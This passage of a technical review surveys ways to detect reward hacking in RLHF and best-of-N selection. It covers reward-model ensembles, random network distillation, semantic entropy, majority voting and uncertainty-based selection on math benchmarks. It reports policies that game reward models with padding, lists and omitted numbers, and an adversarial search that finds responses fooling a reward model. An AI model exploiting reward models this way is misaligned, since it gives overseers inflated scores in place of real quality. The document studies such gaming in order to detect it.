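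Coste and colleagues got much better results from a different test, of whether an ensemble prevents reward hacking. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five smaller reward models on all these labels, each with a different random final layer and the data in a different order. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

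"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-N with N up to 12,500 and judged the winning responses by a large reward model's score. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Detecting disagreement doesn't explain all of these gains, because taking the ensemble's mean score ignores disagreement and also did better than a single model. The clearest evidence that using disagreement helps is that, with noisy labels, quality eventually fell when the mean score chose the winner, but not when the lowest score or the mean with a penalty for variance did.

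When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning instead, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean therefore tends to produce responses that the members disagree about, as expected if many reward hacks get high scores from only some members.

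Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether a more varied ensemble would do better. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. For each of three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries consistent with the source), they fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data like the training data. But on the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

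A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining, while a finetune ensemble combines five built on the same pretrained model. On Reddit summaries, using the largest reward models and averaging their scores, the responses chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat the policy's unselected responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. These responses were judged by a still larger reward model. Because it was trained on the same preferences, it could share some of the ensembles' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge, which also rated the ensembles above single models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it, so penalising disagreement added little in this experiment.

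Even the members of pretrain ensembles shared some reward hacks. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of the policy's answers containing lists to roughly 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the policy was trained to write summaries consistent with the source, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them did not flag the responses.

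### Why the members err together

Suppose every member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The expected variance of the members' scores is then s²(1 − ρ), and the error of their mean has variance s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), where k is the number of members. If ρ = 0.8, disagreement captures only a fifth of the error variance, and averaging five members removes 16% of it, compared with 20% for infinitely many members.

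Building every member on one pretrained model raises ρ because all the members compute their scores from nearly the same features. Suppose the pretrained model has a single feature for both length and thoroughness, because long texts are usually thorough. Annotators prefer thorough responses, so three reward models might give this feature weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If a response padded with repetition has a feature value of 3, it gets scores of 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3. All three are too high, but their variance is only 0.06, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty lowers the mean from 3.00 to 2.97. A separately pretrained model might have learned to distinguish padding from substance.

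Different pretraining doesn't help if the error comes from the preference data. If the longer response was usually the better one in those data, and no comparison included a long, empty response, separately pretrained models could all learn to reward length. In the Reddit data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. They suggest that policy training can produce responses far from the reward models' training examples, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. None of the three rules can correct such an error. If every model gives 5 to a response that deserves 1, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean are all 5.

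### Ordinary and adversarial responses

The usefulness of disagreement also depends on which responses are being ranked. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a much larger one. They measured the correlation between the gap in the two models' scores and the quality of the response, as judged by the larger model. The correlation was only −0.05 on the policy's ordinary responses, so a large gap was no sign of low quality there, but it was −0.70 on responses generated to exploit one of the two models.

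Bukharin and colleagues found these adversarial responses by training a separate policy to produce disagreement between the two models. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other. They used reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize R₁ − λR₂ while keeping R₁ above its average for the prompt. They kept a response only if R₁ − λR₂ was also more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They tested this on 128 prompts, counting the most extreme of four attempts for each. Every counted response scored above average on R₁ but was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average in quality. A policy trained to raise R₁ alone produced such a response only 1.3% of the time.

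The correlation of −0.70 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's notation, the gap is R₁ − λR₂, usually with λ above 1, so it grows when R₂ is low. If the correlation was calculated using this gap, it may mainly show that the second model gives the bad responses low scores. The search is also unlikely to find a bad response that both models score highly, because a high R₂ reduces the gap. The search's high success rate therefore doesn't show how many reward hacks disagreement would catch.

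The attack also worked on real reward models. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against several leading ones, including one with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, each pairing an ordinary response, marked as preferred, with an adversarial one. These labels came from the search instead of annotators. They report that policy training could then continue for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

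For best-of-N, these results favour a threshold over penalising every difference in disagreement. Most candidates are ordinary responses, and penalising differences among them may only add noise. A threshold of 1.96 standard deviations would leave nearly all of them unpenalised, although it would still flag about 13 ordinary responses in a batch of 512 if the gaps were normally distributed.

### When distance and disagreement conflict

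Ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data moved in opposite directions in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), in which Sahoo and colleagues trained a policy at three levels of conservatism. They averaged the reward model's hidden states over each response and measured the cosine distance between that average and the average for the reward model's training responses. More conservative policies produced responses closer to the training average, but the three reward models in the ensemble disagreed more about them. During the later training against the ensemble, the average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 from the least to the most conservative policy. If disagreement rises as responses become less familiar, it should usually increase with distance from the training data.

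This is weak evidence of a general conflict, because it compares only three policies. Sahoo and colleagues report rank correlations of exactly −1 for distance and +1 for disagreement, but with three policies, each of these results has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. The paper also contradicts itself, because its introduction describes the conservative policies' responses as lying in sparse regions of the training distribution. It attributes the rise in disagreement to conservative training making responses less varied, but the three policies had almost the same measured entropy.

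Still, the two measures can differ. The reward models in an ensemble can disagree about a response that is close to the average of the training data if it falls in a gap between clusters, where there are few examples to learn from. They can also disagree about a familiar kind of response if annotators disagreed about it. Sahoo and colleagues gave each reward model a different random sample of the data. Suppose the annotators preferred a certain kind of response in half of its comparisons, but it wins three times out of four in one model's sample and once out of four in another's. The first model will learn a score about 1.1 above that of the alternatives, and the second a score about 1.1 below. Conversely, a distance detector that is sensitive to format might flag the lists that the whole ensemble of Eisenstein and colleagues overrated.

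Disagreement is only an indirect measure of how unfamiliar a response is. It can come from a lack of similar training examples, conflicting labels, or random differences in training. Ensemble members can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

### When RND measures the same thing as an ensemble

RND uses neither labels nor an ensemble, but its error measures ensemble variance in one idealised case. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared error, when the RND target is a random network with the same architecture as the predictor and the ensemble members. If the target has K outputs, half of RND's mean squared error over those outputs has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 ensemble members.

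The proof relies on a known result about very wide networks. After training on inputs x_i with labels y_i, such a network's prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ a_i(x) · (y_i − f₀(x_i)),

where f₀ is the network before training. The weight a_i(x) determines how far a correction at x_i carries over to x. It depends on the architecture and the training inputs, but not on the network's random starting weights or the labels.

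Take two networks, a single training input with the label 2, and a weight of 0.8 for the new input.

| | Before training, at the training input | Before training, at the new input | After training, at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.50 |
| Network 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.8 × (2 − 0.1) = 1.32 |

The networks differ by 0.18 at the new input. If the label were 7, they would predict 5.50 and 5.32, which still differ by 0.18. In this setting, an ensemble's disagreement depends on the inputs it trained on but not on their labels.

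The same two networks can be used for RND, with network 1 as the predictor and the untrained network 2 as the target. The predictor is trained to match the target's output at the training input, which is 0.1. After training, the predictor gives 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.02 at the new input, where the target gives −0.2. The error is again 0.18. An RND error is therefore the difference between two ensemble members that started from the same weights as the predictor and the target. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance, which is why the theorem halves the RND error.

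In an infinitely wide network, the K outputs behave like K independent networks even though they share their hidden layers, so their average squared error has K independent terms. The sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 members also has K independent terms, because estimating the mean removes one. An RND network with four outputs is therefore as noisy a measure as an ensemble of five, both with a relative error of 71%. With 512 outputs, the relative error falls to about 6%.

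Zanger and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer networks, with ten training points in three dimensions and 5,000 test points. The difference between ensemble variance and RND error shrank as the networks became wider. How well the result holds for real networks is an open question, because they learn new features during training and infinitely wide networks do not.

The theorem gives some hope of detection without labels, because in the idealised case an RND predictor trained on the reward model's training inputs would measure an ensemble's disagreement without using any of the labels. But the idealised case assumes a squared error and independent random weights, whereas reward models train on comparisons and many reward ensembles start from one pretrained model. RND would also share the ensemble's main weakness. The part of the prediction that comes from the labels, Σ a_i(x) y_i, is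 the same for every member, so if it is wrong for a new response, neither the members' disagreement nor the RND error shows the mistake.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to caution, because caution's target is a trained reward model's features, T(x), and not a random network. Suppose we keep the other assumptions and put T into the same formula. For each feature, the predictor's expected squared error becomes

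v(x) + [T(x) − Σ a_i(x) T(x_i)]².

Here v(x) is the variance of an ensemble trained on the same inputs. The squared term measures how badly the features of the training responses predict the feature of the new one. With a random target, this term would also equal v(x) on average, which gives the factor of two in the theorem. With a trained target, it can be much larger or smaller than v(x), depending on what the reward model has learned.

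The extra term could help, since it can be large for a response on which an ensemble would agree. But because of it, caution's score can't be read as ensemble variance. Zanger and colleagues show that the choice of target matters even for untrained networks. With a specially constructed target, the RND error becomes a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, minus the posterior's mean. Because caution's predictor trains on the policy's responses, v(x) would be the disagreement among models trained on those responses rather than on the preference data.

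### Cheaper substitutes

One way to avoid training several reward models is to keep one and estimate the uncertainty of its last layer only. Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed a lightweight method of this kind in 2024. Let φ be the list of numbers that enters the last layer for a response, so that the reward is wᵀφ, and let d_i be the difference between the two responses' lists in comparison i. Leaving out a weight that Bradley–Terry training gives each comparison, a standard estimate of the reward's variance is

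φᵀ M⁻¹ φ, where M = cI + Σ d_i d_iᵀ.

The constant c keeps the variance finite in directions that no comparison covers. Suppose there are two features and c = 1. In 100 comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first feature only, and in one comparison they differ by 1 in the second feature only. M then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A response with φ = (1, 0) has a variance of about 0.01, while one with φ = (0, 1) has a variance of 0.5, because the data contain little evidence about the second feature.

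This is close to a squared Mahalanobis distance in the reward model's feature space. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes only the sign of d_i, not M, so the labels affect the variance only through the reward model's learned features and the weights left out above. The method needs a reward model trained on labelled data, but no extra labels to estimate its uncertainty. If M were computed from the policy's unlabelled responses instead, the score would be an ordinary distance measure and would no longer estimate the variance of the reward.

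*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* favours Bayesian last-layer methods because they give a normal distribution over the reward in a single pass, and the variance penalty is exact for a normal distribution. But these methods treat the features as fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues object that methods like that of Zhang, Ton and colleagues account for having few comparisons but not for flaws in the pretrained features. If the features don't distinguish a padded response from a thorough one, both get the same reward and uncertainty.

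Distillation is another substitute, in which one network learns to predict an ensemble's disagreement. The responses used for this training need no labels, because the ensemble supplies the targets. Training the ensemble itself still requires labels if its members are reward models, but not if they are language models that learn to predict the next token in plain text.

For next-token predictions, a common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This separates conflict between models from uncertainty they share. Suppose one model gives the token "60" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.693, while each model's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both models gave each token 0.5,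 the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

Token-level disagreement measures uncertainty about the next token rather than the reward, so it too can miss mistakes that the ensemble members share. Distillation also loses an advantage of RND, which flags unfamiliar responses because its predictor has high error on them. A distilled network must instead predict the ensemble's disagreement accurately, and on an unfamiliar response its prediction may as easily be too low as too high.

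## Does agreement between sampled answers show which responses to distrust?

Even without an ensemble, one can sample several responses to a prompt from a single model and check whether their answers agree. Only the answers are compared, not the wording, so an oddly written response can still agree with an ordinary one. Measuring agreement requires no quality labels and, in best-of-N, no extra samples, because the candidates can be compared with each other.

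### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. One problem asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's most likely solution gave 40 miles, but two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different reasoning. Voting works when correct solutions agree, as these two did, while incorrect ones give a variety of answers.

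Weighting each vote by the solution's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than the unweighted vote. Wang and colleagues found that these probabilities were nearly equal for all the solutions to a problem. The vote share was more informative, because accuracy was higher on problems where more of the samples agreed. For a single response, the uncertainty score is 1 − p, where p is the share of samples with the same answer.

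In the earlier ticket example, responses B, C and E answer 60, D answers 50 and A never reaches a number. B, C and E each score 0.4, D scores 0.8, and A scores 1 because it has no answer to match. Both wrong responses score higher than all the right ones, so the AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 1, compared with 0.5 for the earlier unusualness scores. C's reasoning is odd but correct, and its score is as low as those of the other right responses. D scores high only because few responses made its mistake. If most had made it, the right responses would have scored higher than the ones with that mistake.

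Selecting by this score alone is majority voting, which Yu and colleagues left out of their tests of caution. It ignores responses with no readable answer, so it would also remove those missing the "####" line, whose removal may explain part of caution's gain. One response with an inflated reward can't win the vote. As N grows, the vote settles on the policy's most common answer, so accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. But a right answer the policy rarely gives will almost never win, whereas a good reward model could find it.

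### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers but not for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning first:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to a question about France's capital. A separate language model judges entailment.
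3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

The standard version estimates each group's probability, p, from the probabilities the model gave the answers. A discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead, and it performed about as well. If ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into groups of seven, two and one, the discrete version estimates p as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

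| Group | Answers | p | −ln p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.802. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.303 if no two did. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would score 2.303 even if they all meant Canberra.

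Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and simple maths. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping sometimes went wrong. For example, a model asked when a television service launched answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method counted these as different answers, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

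### One score per prompt or one per response

Semantic entropy, like the spread of the density in Semantic Self-Distillation, is a property of the prompt, so it can't rank candidate answers to the same prompt. All ten answers about Australia share the value 0.802. Best-of-N needs a score that can differ between answers, such as 1 − p or −ln p. The average of −ln p over the ten answers is the semantic entropy.

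In the next table, the rewards are those of the highest-scoring response in each group, and the penalty has a weight of 2.

| Group | Reward | Reward − 2 × entropy | Reward − 2 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.0 | −0.6 | **0.4** |
| Sydney | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Melbourne | **2.0** | **0.4** | 0.2 |

Melbourne wins with the plain reward and with the entropy penalty, while Canberra wins with the penalty on each response. If the weight on this last penalty is very large, the majority vote determines the answer, and the reward model only ranks the responses that give that answer. Reward hacking could then affect the style of the selected response, but not its answer.

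This distinction limits how far published AUROCs apply to best-of-N. The figure of 0.790 comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it shows that high entropy marks questions a model tends to get wrong, not that any agreement score can rank several answers to the same question.

### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

Sampling ten answers per question takes far more compute than sampling one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a linear classifier to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low from one of the model's hidden states. For each training question, they record the hidden state, sample ten answers and compute the semantic entropy. They choose the cut-off between high and low that minimises the variation in entropy within the two groups. The training target comes entirely from the model's own unlabelled responses.

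The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the highest values, for Llama 2 7B on biomedical questions, probably come from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. A better test was to give the same model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe fell too, although its training had included no such passages. The probes predicted mistakes less well than sampling ten answers did. They did better than probes trained on correctness labels when the training data lacked the kind of question being tested.

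One version of the probe reads the last token of the prompt, so it gives every candidate the same score. Another reads a token at the end of the response, so its output can differ between candidates. But this probe was not trained to tell candidates apart, because each training question contributed only one response and the target was the entropy for the whole prompt. A probe for best-of-N could instead be trained on all ten responses to predict the share of samples that agree with each one.

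In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sample 100 answers per question, treat the frequency of each answer as the model's confidence in it, and fine-tune the model to state that confidence after the answer. They need correctness labels only to convert frequencies into probabilities and to control how many wrong answers enter the training data.

### How agreement compares with other scores

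On questions with one short answer, agreement usually beats the alternatives that need no labels, but the margin varies. On GSM8K, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for self-consistency, 0.694 for perplexity and 0.636 for the model's stated confidence. On Hager and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy with 20 samples reached only 0.60 to 0.67. Token probabilities, calibrated on labelled data, reached 0.53 to 0.64, and the two methods were within 0.005 of each other in two of the four comparisons. One likely reason is that wrong answers match more often when there are few options. Two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time, while two incorrect calculations rarely produce the same number.

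The ranking of agreement scores also changes with the dataset. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared each response with 15 others on six sets of questions. One score, the average embedding similarity between the original response and the others, was among the best on a set of science questions and among the worst on PopQA, which asks for obscure facts. Scores based on entailment or contradiction were the most reliable of the agreement scores. On SVAMP, which contains simple maths problems, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.88 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 0.51 for the better of two language models asked to judge the answers. Both models in the study are old, and a current one might be a much better judge.

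Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia, GSM8K and programming problems, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. They too found that results depend on the task and on whether the model reasons before answering. Two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both use the similarity of every pair of responses. Deg is based on each response's average similarity to all the responses, and EigV is a continuous version of the number of groups. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the averages in the Australian example are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the vote shares, and EigV is 3. The advantage over strict grouping is that partial matches, such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", can have a similarity between 0 and 1.

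The ranking of the scores changes again when questions have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how well each score picks out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. These are some of its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Score | One right answer | Ambiguous question | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
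| Semantic density | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.528 |
| EigV | 0.680 | 0.591 | 0.614 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.530 | 0.640 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.643 |

Semantic density measures how many of the sampled answers are close in meaning to a given answer, so unlike the other three scores it can rank candidate answers. It was the best score for questions with one right answer and the worst of these four for questions with several. That makes sense, because few samples may be close in meaning to a right answer when the samples are spread over other right answers.

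Grouping by meaning made almost no difference in this test, as the last two rows show. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ungrouped entropy adjusted for length, which did worse here too, at 0.524 for questions with one right answer. Some of the advantage they attribute to grouping may therefore come from a weak baseline.

Each additional sample tends to help less than the one before. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain, and *SeSE* (2025) reports that the number of samples "does not need to be large" for short or long answers. The standard error of an answer's vote share is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the probability of that answer and M is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time. The majority is right 84%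 of the time with 5 samples, 92% with 11 and over 99% with 41. If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong at those same rates.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement is most misleading when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's most likely answer, sample 15 more, and count a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 15 have the same meaning. The next table gives the range of AUROCs for separating self-consistent errors and other errors from right answers, across four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

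| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Almost by definition, semantic entropy performs poorly on errors that every sample shares, because their entropy is near zero. The drop in the other two scores is more informative, since neither measures agreement between samples. The model is also likely to give a repeated error a high probability and to label it correct when prompted to check it.

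Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The share of mistakes that agreement can't catch therefore rises with scale. This fits Ou and colleagues' finding that larger models have lower uncertainty scores. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help with consistent errors. They had argued that arbitrary errors were the main kind, because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on correctness labels, and such a classifier could in principle catch both kinds. That argument may have been right for the models they tested, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, but it may apply less to stronger ones.

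How common these errors look depends on how they are defined and on the sampling temperature. If the model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, that answer would win nearly every majority vote, but it would appear in all 15 samples, as the test requires, only about 21% of the time. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability at 0.5 is 0.94, which raises the chance of 15 matches from about 4% to 40%.

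When every sampled answer makes the same error, penalizing disagreement does little harm to a best-of-N ranking, because there is no right candidate to select. But anyone who takes the agreement as evidence that the answer is right will be misled. The penalty harms the ranking when the wrong answer is common but not universal. If seven of the ten answers about Australia had been Sydney and two Canberra, it would have pushed the right answer down the ranking.

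Using a second model can expose some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Several earlier methods sample answers from both models and check whether they match, which needs no labels but requires 10 to 20 extra responses per question. Tan and colleagues instead have the second model read the response once, and use correctness labels to train a classifier on that model's hidden states.

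They attribute the benefit to the two models making different errors, and recommend a larger model from another family. In their comparison, size mattered more than family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, switching the second model from Qwen to a Llama model of similar size raised the AUROC by about 0.01, while increasing its size from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters raised it by about 0.03. So part of the benefit may come from the second model answering the questions better. A weaker second model would often disagree with right answers, and two models trained on much the same text could share a popular misconception, as reward models in an ensemble share errors.

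### Long and open-ended responses

Two samples of a long response may differ because they cover different topics. For example, one biography may describe a person's family where another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues handle this by breaking the text into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The claim's uncertainty score is the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions.

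On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, entropy across sampled answers detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. With four answers per question, though, the entropy can take only five values, from 0 when all four agree to 1.39 when none do. Best-of-N would also need one score for the whole response. Averaging over claims would favour a response with a few safe claims over one that makes more claims, some of them risky. Similarly, reward models that scored consistency with a source led a policy to leave out numbers.

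Another approach compares whole responses. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) describes such methods as computing uncertainty from a table of similarities between every pair of responses. The result depends heavily on the measure of similarity. A simple one, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words two responses share by the number that appear in either. The index is 0.71 for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon", which contradict each other, but only 0.17 for the first sentence and the bare answer "Paris", which agree. The paper therefore also compares the facts that each response states.

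Testing for entailment and testing for contradiction also give different results on long text. Two accurate essays about different causes of a war neither entail nor contradict each other. Semantic entropy uses entailment, so it counts them as disagreeing. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores is the average probability that a response does not contradict the others, so it counts them as agreeing. That score suits long factual answers better, but it would give low uncertainty to a response that says nothing definite.

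When a prompt asks for a poem or advice, there may be no fact for the samples to agree on. A response's average similarity to the others then measures how typical it is of what the policy writes for that prompt, much like a density fitted to each prompt separately. Scoring responses this way could flag one that goes off topic or is padded with random words. It could also penalise the most original poem, and it would miss a habit that most of the samples share, such as answering everything with a list.

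## How much do the training prompts and the difficulty of the task matter?

A trained detector's standard for an ordinary response depends on the prompts in its reference set. Developers rarely have prompts that match everything users will ask, so the detector usually has to work on some subjects that the set doesn't cover. An agreement score doesn't require this transfer between subjects, because it compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt.

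### Caution on harder problems

Yu and colleagues tested caution on unfamiliar prompts by applying the predictor they had trained on GSM8K, without retraining, to two other benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. They kept the same policy and reward model but raised the response limit from 500 to 1,024 tokens.

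| Selection by | MATH-500, best at any N (%) | MATH-500, N = 512 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, best at any N (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 8.5 ± 1.0 | 17.3 ± 1.0 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| Uncertainty score alone | 13.6 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.7 | 22.1 ± 0.4 |
| Both (caution) | 12.3 ± 1.0 | 10.1 ± 0.6 | 18.5 ± 1.0 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |

Adding the reward to the uncertainty score helped slightly on GSM8K, but it lowered performance by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512.

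As on GSM8K, the lowest of the best accuracies is an upper limit on the accuracy of a single random response, apart from sampling noise. The limit is 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. At N = 512, the uncertainty score alone beats a single response by at least 4.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard, so it clearly carries some information there. On MATH-500 the lead could be as small as 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error.

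At N = 512, caution was less accurate than the reward model at its best on both BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, although it had been more accurate on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, caution may have done worse than a single random response. If the reward model lowers accuracy from the start there, its best accuracy of 17.3% is the accuracy of one random response, and drawing 512 responses and applying caution loses 6.3 points. Yu and colleagues write that caution still prevents severe degradation on MATH-500, where its lead over the reward model is 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500.

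### Familiar patterns or readable answers?

Yu and colleagues attribute the results to difficulty. They argue that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model falls back on spurious correlations, while the uncertainty score still ranks responses higher when they match familiar patterns. This may explain why the reward model fails, but not why the uncertainty score succeeds. A solution to a logic puzzle can resemble a school maths solution and still be wrong, so the explanation also needs a reason why resemblance would indicate correctness.

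One possible link is whether the response contains an answer that the grader can read. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few options, and several are yes-or-no questions, so a response that reasons badly but states an option is often right by luck. Bad reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to push accuracy down to 1.7%. Either few of the selected responses had a readable answer (about 7%, if a quarter of readable answers were right by luck), or the reward model strongly favoured wrong options. The first explanation fits the GSM8K examples, in which the reward model preferred responses without the final answer line.

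The prompt's instruction could have made this worse. For GSM8K, Yu and colleagues asked for a "final numerical answer". If they used the same wording for BIG-Bench Hard, it conflicted with every question whose answer is a word or an option. Many MATH-500 answers are also expressions rather than plain numbers.

Truncation has the same effect as a missing answer. Yu and colleagues raised the token limit because harder problems need more steps, but some responses may still have reached it before giving an answer. By the same calculation as for GSM8K, if about 22% of responses on BIG-Bench Hard were cut off this way, avoiding them would raise accuracy from 17.3% to 22.1%. On MATH-500, a share of about 15% would be enough to raise accuracy from 11.5% to 13.6%, the uncertainty score's best result. At these rates, detecting unfinished responses could account for the whole gain without distinguishing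 good reasoning from bad. The starting accuracies are upper limits, and if the true values are lower, the shares of unfinished responses would have to be larger.

Checking the responses would settle this. If nearly all the responses the reward model picks at N = 512 contain a readable answer, the format explanation is wrong, and the spurious correlations must concern the content of the answers.

### Is caution robust to the choice of prompts?

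Yu and colleagues describe caution's detection as "relatively robust across different prompt distributions", but their experiment varied the test prompts and not the training prompts. Nobody knows how well a predictor trained on responses to BIG-Bench Hard would have done on that benchmark. If it would have reached 23%, training on GSM8K instead lost almost none of the possible gain, whereas a result of 40% would mean that most of it was lost.

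The test also changed several things at once, any of which could cause a drop in performance. BIG-Bench Hard differs from GSM8K in subject, difficulty and type of answer, and its responses could be twice as long. MATH-500 is also maths, but its problems are harder and cover new topics, and its responses are longer.

They say the ideal training prompts would be those used to train the reward model. The predictor was trained on GSM8K instead, so GSM8K is "in-distribution" only for the predictor. The OpenAssistant reward model was trained on human preference data that includes summaries, so school maths may already have been out-of-distribution for it.

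Best-of-N is also a lenient test of transfer, because it only requires ranking responses to the same prompt correctly. A score that does this well on new prompts may still be unable to flag odd responses there. Suppose the prediction error is 0.2 for ordinary GSM8K responses and 0.6 for odd ones, and the corresponding errors for logic puzzles are 1.0 and 1.4. Best-of-N would work equally well on both, but a threshold of 0.5, which separates ordinary from odd responses on GSM8K, would flag every response to the puzzles.

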